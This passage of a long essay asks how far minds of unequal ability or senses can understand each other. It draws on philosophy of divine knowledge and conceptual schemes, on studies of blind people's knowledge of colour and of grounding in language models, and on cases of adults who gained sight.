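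This method gives only part of the other person's experience. A sighted person can't learn from it how echoes sound to someone who depends on them. But it doesn't require anyone to forget anything, and it should work for minds much more capable than ours as long as they too have limits.

### A being with nothing to fear

A mind with no limits would have nothing of this kind to draw on. Philosophers of religion have long argued about such a mind, because many believers hold that God is necessarily all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. In *On the Compossibility of the Divine Attributes* (1978), David Blumenfeld argued that no being could be both all-knowing and all-powerful.

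In Nagasawa's account, the argument depends on the principle that nobody fully comprehends fear, frustration or despair without having felt it. An all-knowing being must fully comprehend every concept, so it must have felt all three. But frustration means being unable to get what one wants, and fear involves a sense of danger. An all-powerful being never fails and is never in danger, so it can't have these feelings. It would therefore lack some knowledge that the weakest creatures have.

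According to a related argument, a perfectly good being can't know what it is like to have an evil desire. One could similarly argue that an all-knowing being can't be surprised or curious, or feel suspense as Ely and colleagues define it, because it never finds anything out.

The philosopher Torin Alter suggested three ways in which God could understand fear without being afraid. God might perceive the fear directly in the minds of frightened creatures. He might know the simpler feelings that make up fear and work out what they would be like together. Or he might give himself a memory of fear that he never felt, as a surgeon might put someone who has never seen red into the brain state that seeing it would have produced.

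Nagasawa rejects all three accounts of how God could know fear, mainly because they conflict with what believers have traditionally said about God. If God learned about fear from creatures, he would depend on them for part of his knowledge. Thomas Aquinas held that God sees everything at once and doesn't reason from one thing to another, so God couldn't work out what fear is like from its parts. God also has no brain to alter, and a false memory would seem to give him a false belief about his past.

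Most of these objections apply only if the greater mind is God. A mind that is merely much smarter than ours could learn from us and reason step by step, and it might have something like a brain that it could alter. Two of Nagasawa's doubts would still apply. Nobody has shown that fear is made of parts that one can feel without being afraid, and it may be impossible to have a false memory without a false belief. The second doubt seems weaker, because people sometimes keep a vivid childhood memory after accepting that the event never happened.

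A mind that was merely more able would also meet Blumenfeld's requirement in the ordinary way, by failing at things. It might want something that the laws of physics don't allow, or have a rival as able as itself. Its frustration might then feel much like that of a child who can't tie a shoelace, but it might still not know how a shoelace can be baffling. Under Blumenfeld's principle, one either has the concept of frustration or lacks it, so the principle doesn't distinguish between knowing the feeling and knowing how something so simple could cause it.

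### Zagzebski on omnisubjectivity

Linda Zagzebski, unlike Blumenfeld, thinks that God knows every creature's experience as the creature knows it. In *Divine subjectivity and intersubjectivity*, she calls this property "omnisubjectivity" and defines it as a complete and perfect grasp of all the subjective states of every being that has them. She uses "subjective" to mean consciousness as it is from the inside, in the first person.

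Her argument starts from the case of Mary in her room, who knows every fact about colour vision but not what it is like to see red. A God who knew only which propositions are true would have the same kind of gap in his knowledge. Perfect knowledge would have no such gap, so if God's knowledge is perfect, he must also know what it is like to be each creature.

This gives a believer a reason to think that God has the property, provided that something could have it. Zagzebski has offered several models of how God could have it, one of which is empathy. When a friend is grieving, we imagine their situation and come to feel something like their grief. God's empathy would be complete and exact, whereas ours is patchy and often mistaken. Another model compares God to someone who can see into people's heads as if their skulls were glass.

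One worry about perfect empathy is that God would lose track of who he is. If his state exactly matched that of a woman who thinks "I am lost in this forest", he would seem to believe that he was lost. Zagzebski answers that God is aware that his state is a copy, according to the Diversity Reading List's *Zagzebski, Linda. Omnisubjectivity*, a summary for philosophy teachers.

That answer creates a new problem. The woman's fear depends on not knowing whether she will get out, and she isn't aware of being a copy of anyone. If God knows that she will find the path in ten minutes, and that he himself was never lost, it is hard to see how his state could be exactly like hers. Some fear can survive this kind of knowledge, since a reader of a novel can dread what is about to happen to the heroine while knowing that she doesn't exist. But readers don't feel exactly what the heroine feels, because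 if they did, they would try to flee.

Another objection concerns creatures with opposite states of mind. One football fan may be certain that their team will win, and another equally certain that it will lose. If one can grasp a state perfectly only by being in it, God would have to be certain of both results at once. Zagzebski could say that God holds each fan's point of view separately, but then God's mind must be divided in some way, with neither part affected by the other or by what God knows about the result.

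Experiences that nobody ever has pose a different problem. If God knows what a bat's sonar is like through direct contact with the experiences of real bats, he would seem not to know what it would have been like to be an animal that never evolved. If he does know that, without any such animal to be in contact with, it is unclear why he needs contact with real bats' experiences to know what their sonar is like.

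More recently, Zagzebski has concluded that God is a "co-subject" of every conscious state. On this view, he shares the lost woman's own fear rather than having a copy of it. Zagzebski describes the position as a form of panentheism, which holds that the universe exists within God. It removes the problem of the inexact copy, but it makes it harder to say in what sense God *understands* the woman. If her fear occurs in God without any of his knowledge affecting it, he may only contain a frightened woman and not be frightened himself. The view needs an account of how the fear and the knowledge that she is safe belong to one subject, which is what a doubter finds hard to imagine.

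### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Nagel thought there might be things that a less able mind could never understand. He notes that infinite numbers of different sizes would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them in the nineteenth century. People would have run out of time to find them. But there might also be facts that humans could never grasp, however long the species lasted, because our minds can't form the right concepts.

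Nagel supported this with a comparison in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). According to Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), he was arguing against the view that everything that exists must be conceivable to us. People whose mental age stays at nine will never understand some truths of mathematics and physics that other people do. Nagel asks us to imagine beings as far above us as we are above those people. It seems there could be truths that only these beings understand.

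Nagel then imagines a world containing only the nine-year-olds. One of them takes up philosophy and wonders whether there are things that nobody like him could ever understand. A friend who told him that the idea makes no sense would be wrong, even though nobody in their world could point to an example.

"Mental age" is a crude notion, since a forty-year-old with a mental age of nine has decades of experience that no child has. But the example requires only that some people can't learn some things that others can, which is hard to deny.

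It is less clear that we are like the nine-year-olds. They may lack something that a mind either has or doesn't have, such as the ability to build new concepts out of old ones without limit. If most adults have that ability, a still cleverer being might reach the same truths faster but no additional ones. For the comparison to work, Nagel has to show that a mind could understand more than ours can, but his example shows only that some minds understand less.

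### A language that nobody could translate

Nagel's main opponent here is Donald Davidson. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he set out to refute the claim that groups of people may think in such different concepts that they live, in effect, in different worlds. Such groups' languages couldn't be translated into each other, so Davidson asked what it would mean for something to be a language if we could translate no significant part of it into ours.

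If we couldn't translate an alien's language, we would need another reason to call it a language. If its sentences organised the world in some foreign way, they would still be about things we know, such as shoes and shirts or mountains and railways, because organising something, like a cupboard, means arranging the things in it. Another possible reason is that its sentences fit all the evidence, but Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true. An alien set of concepts would then be one whose sentences are largely true but can't be translated.

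He thinks that we have no idea of what this would be, because we don't understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who said that a theory of truth for a language must give a statement of a certain form for each of its sentences:

*s* is true if and only if *p*

Here *s* names a sentence of the language, and *p* is the same sentence translated into ours. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation we have nothing to put in place of *p*, so we cannot say under what conditions the alien's sentence would be true.

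Davidson considers an attempt to get round this with a chain of translators, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would have to rely on the Saturnians' word that they were translating, and might wonder whether we had understood *them*.

This is a fair doubt about a single conversation, but the Saturnians could give us better evidence. If they regularly listened to the Plutonians and then correctly told us where the next comet would appear, we would have good reason to think that the Plutonians were saying something, even if we never learned what it was. Davidson's argument is more convincing about what we could recognise as a language without help than about what could be a language.

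He also says in passing that he will neglect "possible asymmetries", but one would expect an asymmetry between minds of very different ability. The abler mind might be able to translate everything we say, while we could translate only the simplest things it says.

### Understanding each word but not the explanation

Edward thinks Nagel never answered Davidson, because Nagel explained why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us without discussing Davidson's argument from Tarski. Edward compares this to answering someone who denies free will by explaining why people believe in it. This criticism seems a little hard on Nagel. If the nine-year-old's friend could use Davidson's argument and reach a false conclusion, something must be wrong with the argument, whether or not Nagel can say what.

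Edward's own example suggests how both of them could be right. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and show how on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests show that the child understands simpler cases but will never understand one this complicated.

The child knows every concept in the chess explanation, such as kings, pawns and moves, but still can't understand it. Edward says superior beings might likewise say true things that we could translate into English word for word and still not understand. Davidson could then keep his claim that every language can be translated into ours while agreeing with Nagel that some truths may be beyond us.

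This saves Davidson's argument, but it also means that the argument doesn't guarantee upward understanding. For that, he would have to show that anyone who can translate a sentence can also understand what it says, and the child at the chessboard is a counterexample. Nagel no longer needs the more doubtful idea of concepts that humans could never form, because explanations too complicated for humans to understand would be enough.

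### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson's views on translation also bear on downward understanding. He thinks we can't begin to interpret a stranger's words without assuming that the stranger is right about most things. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. If a friend with good eyesight and a clear view of a passing ketch says "Look at that handsome yawl", he is more likely to be using "yawl" to mean what we call a ketch than to have mistaken one kind of boat for another. We can notice this small difference because we agree about nearly everything else, such as that there is a boat, that it is sailing past, and that it is worth looking at.

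In later papers Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything. He argued that this interpreter would work out what we believe in the same way as anyone else, and so must find that we mostly agree with it. Since everything it believes is true, most of what we believe must be true as well. Davidson used this argument against sceptics who say that we might be wrong about nearly everything. Reynolds (1993) quotes and defends it in *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters*.

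Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that the argument shows only what such an interpreter would find *if* it existed. The world might have to be very different to contain one, and our beliefs might be true in that world but false in this one. Reynolds answers by comparing our world with one that differs only in what is needed for the interpreter to exist. If our beliefs are mostly true there, he argues, they should be mostly true here.

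A more basic objection is that an interpreter can understand us without agreeing with us. *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument* (Ward 1989) discusses Jonathan Bennett's version of this objection. Reynolds defends the requirement of agreement with the example of a man who has no idea what clouds and the sun are made of. The man still believes that clouds bring rain, that the sun gives light and heat, and that both are too far away to hit with a stone. If he denied all of this, we would have no reason to say that his beliefs were about clouds and the sun.

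This is convincing for simple beliefs about things people can see. If it is right, any mind that could understand what we say would have something in common with us. But the shared beliefs could be a tiny part of what the abler mind believes. Suppose a child has a thousand beliefs, 900 of them true, and the interpreter has a billion. The two share 900 beliefs, which is 90% of the child's but less than one in a million of the interpreter's. These figures are only an illustration, because Reynolds warns that we have no good way of counting beliefs. He does say that an interpreter may know a great deal about subjects on which the other person has no beliefs.

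Charity can also mislead an abler mind. An adult who assumed a child was right wherever possible might credit the child with seeing a fork the child had missed. Davidson allows for mistakes we can explain, but the philosopher Richard Grandy's rival "principle of humanity" gives more weight to such mistakes. Under this principle, we should attribute to a person the beliefs it would make sense for them to have, true or false. This seems closer to what a good teacher does, but the teacher must already have some idea of what makes sense to a beginner.

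Neither principle requires the interpreter to share our feelings. It could find the game uninteresting and still understand why blocking a diagonal pleases the child.

Ward also asks whether *we* could interpret the omniscient being. In his version of the argument, we must be able to in principle, or we would have no reason to think it was saying anything. He suggests supposing that it speaks our language, but Edward's chess example shows that this might not help much.

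### Problems closed to human minds

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn argues that humans will never solve that problem. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property or theory. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can understand, and monkeys to things that humans can. He sees no reason to expect the human mind to be free of such limits.

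His example is how the brain produces consciousness. He believes that some ordinary natural property of the brain explains it, and that we can look for this property in two ways. We can attend to our own minds, which teaches us about conscious experience but nothing about brain cells. Or we can study the brain, where we find cells, chemicals and electrical signals, all arranged in space, but never an experience. Any theory we build to explain these will contain more things of the same sort. So neither method gives us the concept that connects experience to the brain, although a differently built mind might find the answer easy.

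The argument works only if we have no other way to form concepts. Physicists have often arrived at concepts that seem remote from anything they observed, and it is hard to rule out that someone will do the same for consciousness. Nagel (1998) also thinks our present concepts are inadequate, but he concludes that we need to develop better ones. A problem we could never solve would look to us much like one that nobody has solved yet.

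Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. He pointed out that a monkey isn't baffled by questions about electrons, because it can't understand the questions. We do understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness, which may be a sign that we could understand the answer. But the sign isn't reliable, since Edward's child understands the question of how one player could have forced checkmate and never understands the answer.

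The physicist David Deutsch denies that anything is closed to us in McGinn's sense. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He bases part of his case on a result from the theory of computation, that a simple computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that a more powerful one can. Deutsch believes that thinking is a kind of computation, so a greater mind could differ from ours only in speed, memory and perhaps knowledge. We could make up for all of these with notes, computers and patience. He applies this argument to both aliens and AI systems.

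He also argues that believing in things that other minds can explain and we can't is like believing in the supernatural, since in both cases we suppose that part of the world will never make sense to us. But Nagel and McGinn don't say that such things have no explanation, and a nine-year-old can decide that general relativity is beyond him without believing in the supernatural.

The argument from computation also has a gap. Someone with a pencil and a vast supply of paper could follow written instructions through every step of a greater mind's thinking and reach the right answer without knowing what it means. John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. Some philosophers reply that the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they do, the man doesn't,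 and people who ask whether humans could follow a greater mind usually want to know whether the person would understand it.

Deutsch could answer that humans don't have to follow such instructions blindly. They can look for patterns in the steps, name them and build up an explanation piece by piece, as they have done throughout the history of science. This answer may be true, and the method has worked remarkably well so far. But the answer is a claim about how people form concepts, which the theory of computation doesn't prove.

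### Impossible in principle, or only too long

Deutsch's argument is stronger for problems that only need more time or memory. For example, a child checking a forced mate in four in chess needs to be told the winning side's moves, but has to consider every reply by the other side. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, and there are three replies before the final move, so the child would have at most about 27,000 lines (30 × 30 × 30) to check. At ten seconds a line, this would take about 75 hours. A patient child with a notebook could do it, and would then know for certain that the mate works.

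The child would probably still not see why it works. A strong player sees that the king can't escape on one side of the board, and so can ignore thousands of lines of play at once. Seeing this requires keeping several facts in mind together, and a notebook doesn't help much because the child can read only one line of it at a time. A less able mind can therefore fail to understand a smarter mind's work even when it can check that work.

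Checking also becomes impossible for one person when the problem is large enough. Someone who read one step of an argument every second, for sixteen hours a day and eighty years, would get through about 1.7 billion steps. An argument of a trillion steps would take some 600 such lifetimes. Every step might use only concepts that humans understand, and 600 people could divide the steps between them, but none of them would have followed the whole argument. Some mathematical proofs are already too long for anyone to read. Someone may later find a shorter proof, but one may not exist.

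Deutsch would say that we could overcome such limits by adding to our own memory and speed. Nagel might not disagree. As Edward reads him, "we" means people with mental powers not dramatically different from Nagel's own, so someone with a greatly improved mind would no longer be one of us. Nagel is therefore describing what humans can do as they are, while Deutsch includes what they could become. A person who can't follow a smarter mind today may agree with Deutsch that nothing rules it out in principle, but that doesn't bring them any closer to following it.

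## Studies comparing blind and sighted people

Psychologists can ask people blind from birth what they know about colour, whereas Nagel couldn't ask a bat about its sonar. They can also ask sighted people what they think blindness is like and compare the answers with what blind people say. Here, upward understanding means a blind person's understanding of what sighted people see, and downward understanding means a sighted person's understanding of a blind person's life. The labels refer only to the number of senses, since blind people reason as well as sighted people do.

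John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. In 1690 he described a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Nagel found comparisons of this kind of little use. Locke also thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow while believing that "yellow" meant a texture, as Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*.

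### Blind children and the word "look"

In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied young children who had never seen. One of them, four-year-old Kelli, held out her hands when someone told her to look. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box*, blind children told to "look up" explored the space above them with their hands, while sighted children turned their heads upward, even when blindfolded. The blind children understood "look" to mean exploring with their hands, which is close to its usual meaning.

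Kelli also understood that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. If she had made the mistake Locke expected, she would presumably have thought that people could feel yellow. She applied colour words to physical objects but not to ideas, and she even knew the colours of some things, for example that her dog was golden and grass was green.

### Animals that blind people have never seen

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested adults in more detail. In the 2019 study, Kim and colleagues compared 20 people blind from birth with 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Each person sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers measured how well the two groups' piles agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

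The groups agreed well about shape (0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less about colour (0.35). Sighted people sorted the animals into colour piles such as white, pink, and black-and-white. The blind group's colour piles showed no such pattern. Fifteen of the 20 blind people and 19 of the 20 sighted people judged elephants bigger than rhinos, but only the sighted group consistently judged bears bigger than cows.

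The poor agreement about colour is surprising because colour is the easiest of these features to put into words. Sighted people labelled each colour pile with only a word or two, while their labels for shapes were long and varied from person to person. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Their answers support this. Half of the blind group wrongly said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all the sighted people said skin. When asked whether a wolf, a gorilla or a bear had the most different shape, 70% of sighted people chose the wolf, but 63% of blind people chose the gorilla. More than half of the blind group said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, while most sighted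 people said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so reasoning was more reliable than sight in this case.

In a reply to the study, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis argued that what sighted people say does little to help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. This is plausible, since people seldom mention that a swan is white. If so, blind people could learn animal colours from descriptions but don't hear enough of them. Either way, the blind participants had missed facts that sighted children pick up at a zoo.

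### Why two stop signs match

Knowing a list of colours is a small part of understanding colour. In a later experiment, Kim, Bedny and others questioned 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people (described in Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). When asked the common colour of a banana, only half of the blind group said yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted group.

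The researchers also asked whether two objects of the same kind would be the same colour. Both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs probably would be, but that two books were less likely to match. A strawberry's colour comes from its nature and a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, but a publisher can choose any colour for a book.

The next test used objects from an imaginary island, so nobody could have memorised the answers. The objects included a green gem that the islanders used for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals around the home. The blind and sighted groups again gave similar answers about which kinds of object would keep their colour from one example to the next, and they gave similar explanations. For objects whose colour has a function, about half of each group appealed to convention and about a quarter said that the colour made the object easier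 to see.

These results are nearly the opposite of what Locke expected, as Bedny points out in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). Locke thought blind people would pick up facts about colour without understanding them. Bedny says that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

Blind people can use this understanding to estimate things nobody has told them. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Both groups gave higher numbers for a fairy tale book than for an instruction manual, and for fruit sweets than for painkillers. The researchers also compared each person's answers with the average of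 a separate sighted group. The typical correlation was somewhat lower for blind people (0.59) than for sighted people (0.72).

The two groups often gave different reasons for the same answer. One sighted person remembered that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind person explained that people make such books colourful because the books are for children and colours grab a child's attention.

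### Agreeing about red without having seen it

Blind people also know a good deal about how colours relate to each other. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people arrange colours in a circle. Nagel expected this structure to be the easiest to convey. Blind people even share some of sighted people's odd associations. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also thought of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

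People can know a fact about colour without giving it much weight. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables correctly. When they sorted the same foods into groups, they didn't use colour.

Brain scans suggest that blind and sighted people can give the same answer by different means. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which people judged the similarity of colours such as red and blue while in a scanner. Activity in part of the visual cortex reflected the colours' similarity in sighted people, while activity in a region involved in language did so in blind people. Wang and colleagues (2020) found similar evidence when they studied knowledge of objects' typical colours. They concluded that the brain holds two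 forms of such knowledge, one from the senses and one from language and reasoning.

All these studies test what people can say or work out about colour, which is closer to prediction than to knowing what it is like to see red. A blind person could answer every question correctly and still lack what Mary gains when she leaves her room. Only people who gained sight later in life could compare knowing about colour without seeing it to actually seeing it.

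### What language models learn from text

Blind people have touch, hearing and a body, so studies of them can't show how much can be learned from language alone. A language model trained only on text is a better test of that. Hauptman and colleagues asked a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 their questions about colourful objects. Its answers had a typical correlation of 0.5 with those of individual blind and sighted people, lower than either group's agreement with the sighted average. It explained its answer about instruction manuals by describing what "most I've seen" look like, although it had never seen one. It had learned to write such sentences from text written by sighted people.

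Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Some scales, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct connection with a sense. Others measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through movements of each part of the body. For "flower", for example, a model had to rate how much people experience flowers by smelling them and how much by moving their torso.

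People disagree with each other about such ratings, so the researchers tested whether each of four models agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. Across 18 scales, this made 72 comparisons. The models did as well as people in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, but in only 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and movement scales.

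GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were trained on images as well as text. Both matched people better than earlier text-only models from the same companies, and they tended to improve most on the scales most closely related to vision. But the newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), however, found that models trained on images were no better than the rest at rating how visual a thing is. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that models with vision were no better than their text-only counterparts at distinguishing sensory contrasts, and were sometimes worse.

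A later experiment makes it harder to treat these ratings as a measure of missing senses. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, extra training on people's ratings of sensation and movement. After training, the model's arrangement of 1,572 words by similarity correlated with people's at 0.72, up from 0.19. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English to 0.58, so the model had learned more than the specific ratings it was trained on.

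The extra training gave the model more information about how people rate words but no new sense, so its inability to smell or touch can't fully explain its low score beforehand. Its high score afterwards also doesn't show that it knows what a flower smells like. When the researchers trained the model on similar information in a question-and-answer format, its ratings hardly improved, which suggests that what it had learned was closely tied to the task.

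More capable models still differ from people in some ways. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts and repeated them with 21 language models. The models' answers about abstract concepts differed greatly and consistently from people's.

### An hour in a blindfold

Schools and universities have used blindfold exercises to show sighted people what blindness is like and increase their sympathy for disabled people. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, found that such exercises can backfire. After simulating blindness, people thought less of blind people's abilities and thought they themselves would be less competent if they became blind.

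Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017), in *Crip for a day*, found more mixed effects in two experiments. In the second, 50 students with and without disabilities tried simulations of low vision, hearing loss and dyslexia. Participants in both experiments felt warmer towards disabled people afterwards, but also more confused, embarrassed and helpless, and their attitudes to interacting with them didn't improve. In the second experiment they also expressed more pity.

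Wearing a blindfold to simulate blindness misleads people because it shows them what it is like to have just lost their sight. They have never learned to use a cane or read Braille, and they still reach for things as a sighted person would. Someone who has been blind for thirty years has organised a whole life without sight, so an hour in a blindfold is a poor basis for judging what that life is like.

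Blindfolded people may be right about how they feel but wrong to assume that blind people feel the same way. A blindfold may give a fair idea of the first days after going blind, which many people presumably find frightening. It gives a much worse idea of the rest of their lives, and almost no idea of being blind from birth.

In an account from CU Boulder, the researchers' university, Silverman suggests that a better exercise would teach some of the skills that blind people use. She also recommends making friends with disabled people. Friends can correct each other's mistakes, which isn't possible for someone alone in a blindfold.

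### How disabled people rate their own lives

Outsiders also tend to misjudge how good a disabled person's life is. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders seem to regard such lives as undesirable. But nearly half did not rate their lives so highly, so it would also be a mistake to assume that everyone adapts.

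*Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a collection of research findings compiled with a disability rights group, gives a more direct comparison. Of people paralysed in all four limbs by a high spinal injury, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency medical staff expected their own quality of life to be average or better if they had such an injury. These staff know far more medicine than most people, but they meet patients in the first hours after an accident, so, like a sighted person wearing a blindfold, they see the initial loss without seeing the years of life after it.

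The gap has other possible explanations. The unhappiest patients may have died or refused to take part. People may also judge an "average" life by comparison with others in their own position. Or they may have come to care about different things, like Paul's vampires, in which case the patients and the medical staff could both be right by their own standards. None of these explanations is a reason to prefer the guess of outsiders, who haven't had the experience. Koch (2000) called his reply to Albrecht and Devlieger *The illusion of paradox*, and there is no paradox if outsiders are bad at guessing.

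### Telling a model that its sight is poor

Researchers have run a version of the blindfold exercise with language models. Designers hope to ask a model to role-play a particular person and learn from its answers whether, say, someone with poor sight could read a sign. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) showed clear photographs to 14 models that can process images, told them their eyesight was poor, and asked them to name the object in each photograph.

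Describing the blur to the models made no difference. At the most severe level, people could only guess at the blurred photographs, but models that were told about the blur and not shown it still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly. When Chen blurred the photographs given to the models, every model did worse, and seven of them lost about as much accuracy as people did.

Chen asked three leading models to estimate how well people with each level of eyesight would do. The estimates showed between 80% and 98% of the actual loss from blurred vision. When asked to play people with blurred vision, the models didn't reproduce that loss.

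Chen also compared the models with 56 people with low vision, blurring the images with a filter based on each person's eyesight. For most models the filter was about right on average, but for individuals it was less accurate than simply assuming that people can read print as small as the letters they can identify on an eye chart. For instance, the filter couldn't represent damage to the centre of the retina, which can leave someone able to identify single letters but not to read a sentence in print of the same size.

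### A missing sense and weaker reasoning

People who compare a gap in intelligence to blindness are usually asking whether a less able mind could follow an abler one. The studies of colour may make this look easier than it is. Blind people did well on colour because they could reason from what they knew, such as who buys fairy tale books and why. A missing sense takes away one source of information but not the ability to reason. A less able person who can see has all the information that sight provides but is worse at reasoning, which is what helped blind people most.

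The analogy also makes downward understanding look easier than it is, for a different reason. Sighted people can correct their mistakes about blindness fairly easily, because blind people can explain in detail what their lives are like and what sighted people get wrong. But a child who doesn't look for forks can't tell an adult that they lack this rule.

A blindfold imitates a sudden loss of sight, and a similar problem probably arises when a clever person tries to imagine being less clever. They might recall struggling to fill in a simple form after a sleepless night, but that is also a sudden loss. Someone who has always found forms hard may have a friend who helps with them, and may rarely think about forms.

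A text-only AI model might reason better than any human and still have fewer senses than a human baby. When it comes to understanding what people see and feel, it is in some ways like the blind adults in Bedny's experiments. Those experiments give some reason to expect that such a model could understand why people paint stop signs red. But blind people share hunger, pain and the use of their hands with sighted people, and a text-only model has none of these to reason from.

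## Reports from people who gained or lost an ability

Mill's judge has to know both lives, but most blind and sighted people have known only one. The exceptions are adults who grew up blind and gained sight through surgery, and adults who went blind after decades of seeing. Only they can compare the two conditions from experience, and even they must rely on memory for one of them.

If one man gains sight and then stops enjoying what he enjoyed when he was blind, we learn that this can happen, but not how often it happens or whether the new sight caused it. If he says he was happier blind, he may be misremembering, and he can't check with his earlier self. It helps if other people wrote down what he was like while he was blind.

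### S.B., who gained sight at 52

*Recovery from Early Blindness* (Gregory and Wallace, 1963) describes a man, S.B., who lost his sight at about ten months old and regained it through corneal grafts about fifty years later. While blind, he grew vegetables, mended things in his shed, and went on long cycle rides with a hand on a friend's shoulder. His wife said he would cross any street in his town alone.

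Much of what S.B. had learned by touch helped him to see. In hospital, Gregory and Wallace found that he could tell the time from a wall clock, because he had always felt the hands of a watch with no glass. He recognised capital letters, which he had learned from blocks at school, but not small letters, which the school hadn't taught. In a London museum they showed him a lathe in a glass case, and he could make out only what he thought was a handle. When an attendant opened the case, S.B. ran his hands over the machine with his eyes shut, stepped back, looked at it and said, "Now that I've felt it I can see."

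He also kept his old skills. Six months after the operation he could still find his way about without his eyes, and could detect houses and doors from the echoes of his footsteps. But he lost his pride in what he had done as a blind man. Gregory and Wallace thought his earlier achievements now seemed paltry to him. He had been cheerful and rather dominant, but he became depressed. He died in August 1960, less than two years after the first graft.

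S.B. could still do what he used to do, and presumably remembered being proud of it, but he no longer felt the pride. Agar fears this kind of loss, though seeing may not have caused it directly. People had admired S.B. for fitting his own stove while blind, but once he could see, he was a labourer whose workmates teased him for being unable to read. The surgeon Beer, who operated on blind patients around 1800, had noticed a similar gloom in them and suspected injured pride, because they suddenly found themselves behind other people of their age. Someone who became more able than everyone around them would not have this reason to be unhappy.

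Other facts make the case harder to interpret. S.B. was in pain from shingles, and his wife thought ill-treatment years earlier had damaged his health. Gregory and Wallace first met him seven weeks after the first graft, so they relied partly on other people's accounts of what he had been like before. He had also never been completely blind, since surgeons can help only eyes that still respond to light. According to school records that Gregory and Wallace found, at age nine he could count fingers a metre away.

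### Virgil, who gained sight and lost it again

In *To See and Not See* (1993), the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes a similar patient, whom he calls Virgil. Virgil was a massage therapist who had been nearly blind since early childhood and had his cataracts removed at fifty. When the bandages came off, he saw light, movement and colour but had no idea what they were until the surgeon spoke and he realised he was looking at a face. For weeks he could see a paw, a nose or an ear but couldn't put them together into a cat. His cat and dog were both black and white, and he had to touch them to be sure which was which.

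Virgil had worked happily for decades and thought he knew his clients' bodies. Now he saw blemishes on skin that had felt perfectly smooth, and they slightly disgusted him. He found it a relief to shut his eyes while he worked. He still knew about the blemishes, so his relief suggests that seeing them bothered him more than knowing about them. An adult playing noughts and crosses can't get the same relief, because they would still be aware of a fork (a move that makes two threats at once) with their eyes shut.

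A few months later Virgil fell gravely ill and lost almost all his new sight. When Sacks gave him a bowl of fruit, his face lit up as he described the fuzz of a peach and the waxy skin of a plum. He laughed when he touched a wax pear that had fooled sighted people. He evidently still enjoyed touching things after gaining and losing his sight.

Sacks concludes that Virgil received his second blindness as a gift, though the evidence for this interpretation is mixed. Virgil had found seeing exhausting, but he had also gone home for Christmas and seen his mother for the first time in more than forty years, which Sacks calls a pure joy. Virgil's own comment on losing his sight was "These things happen."

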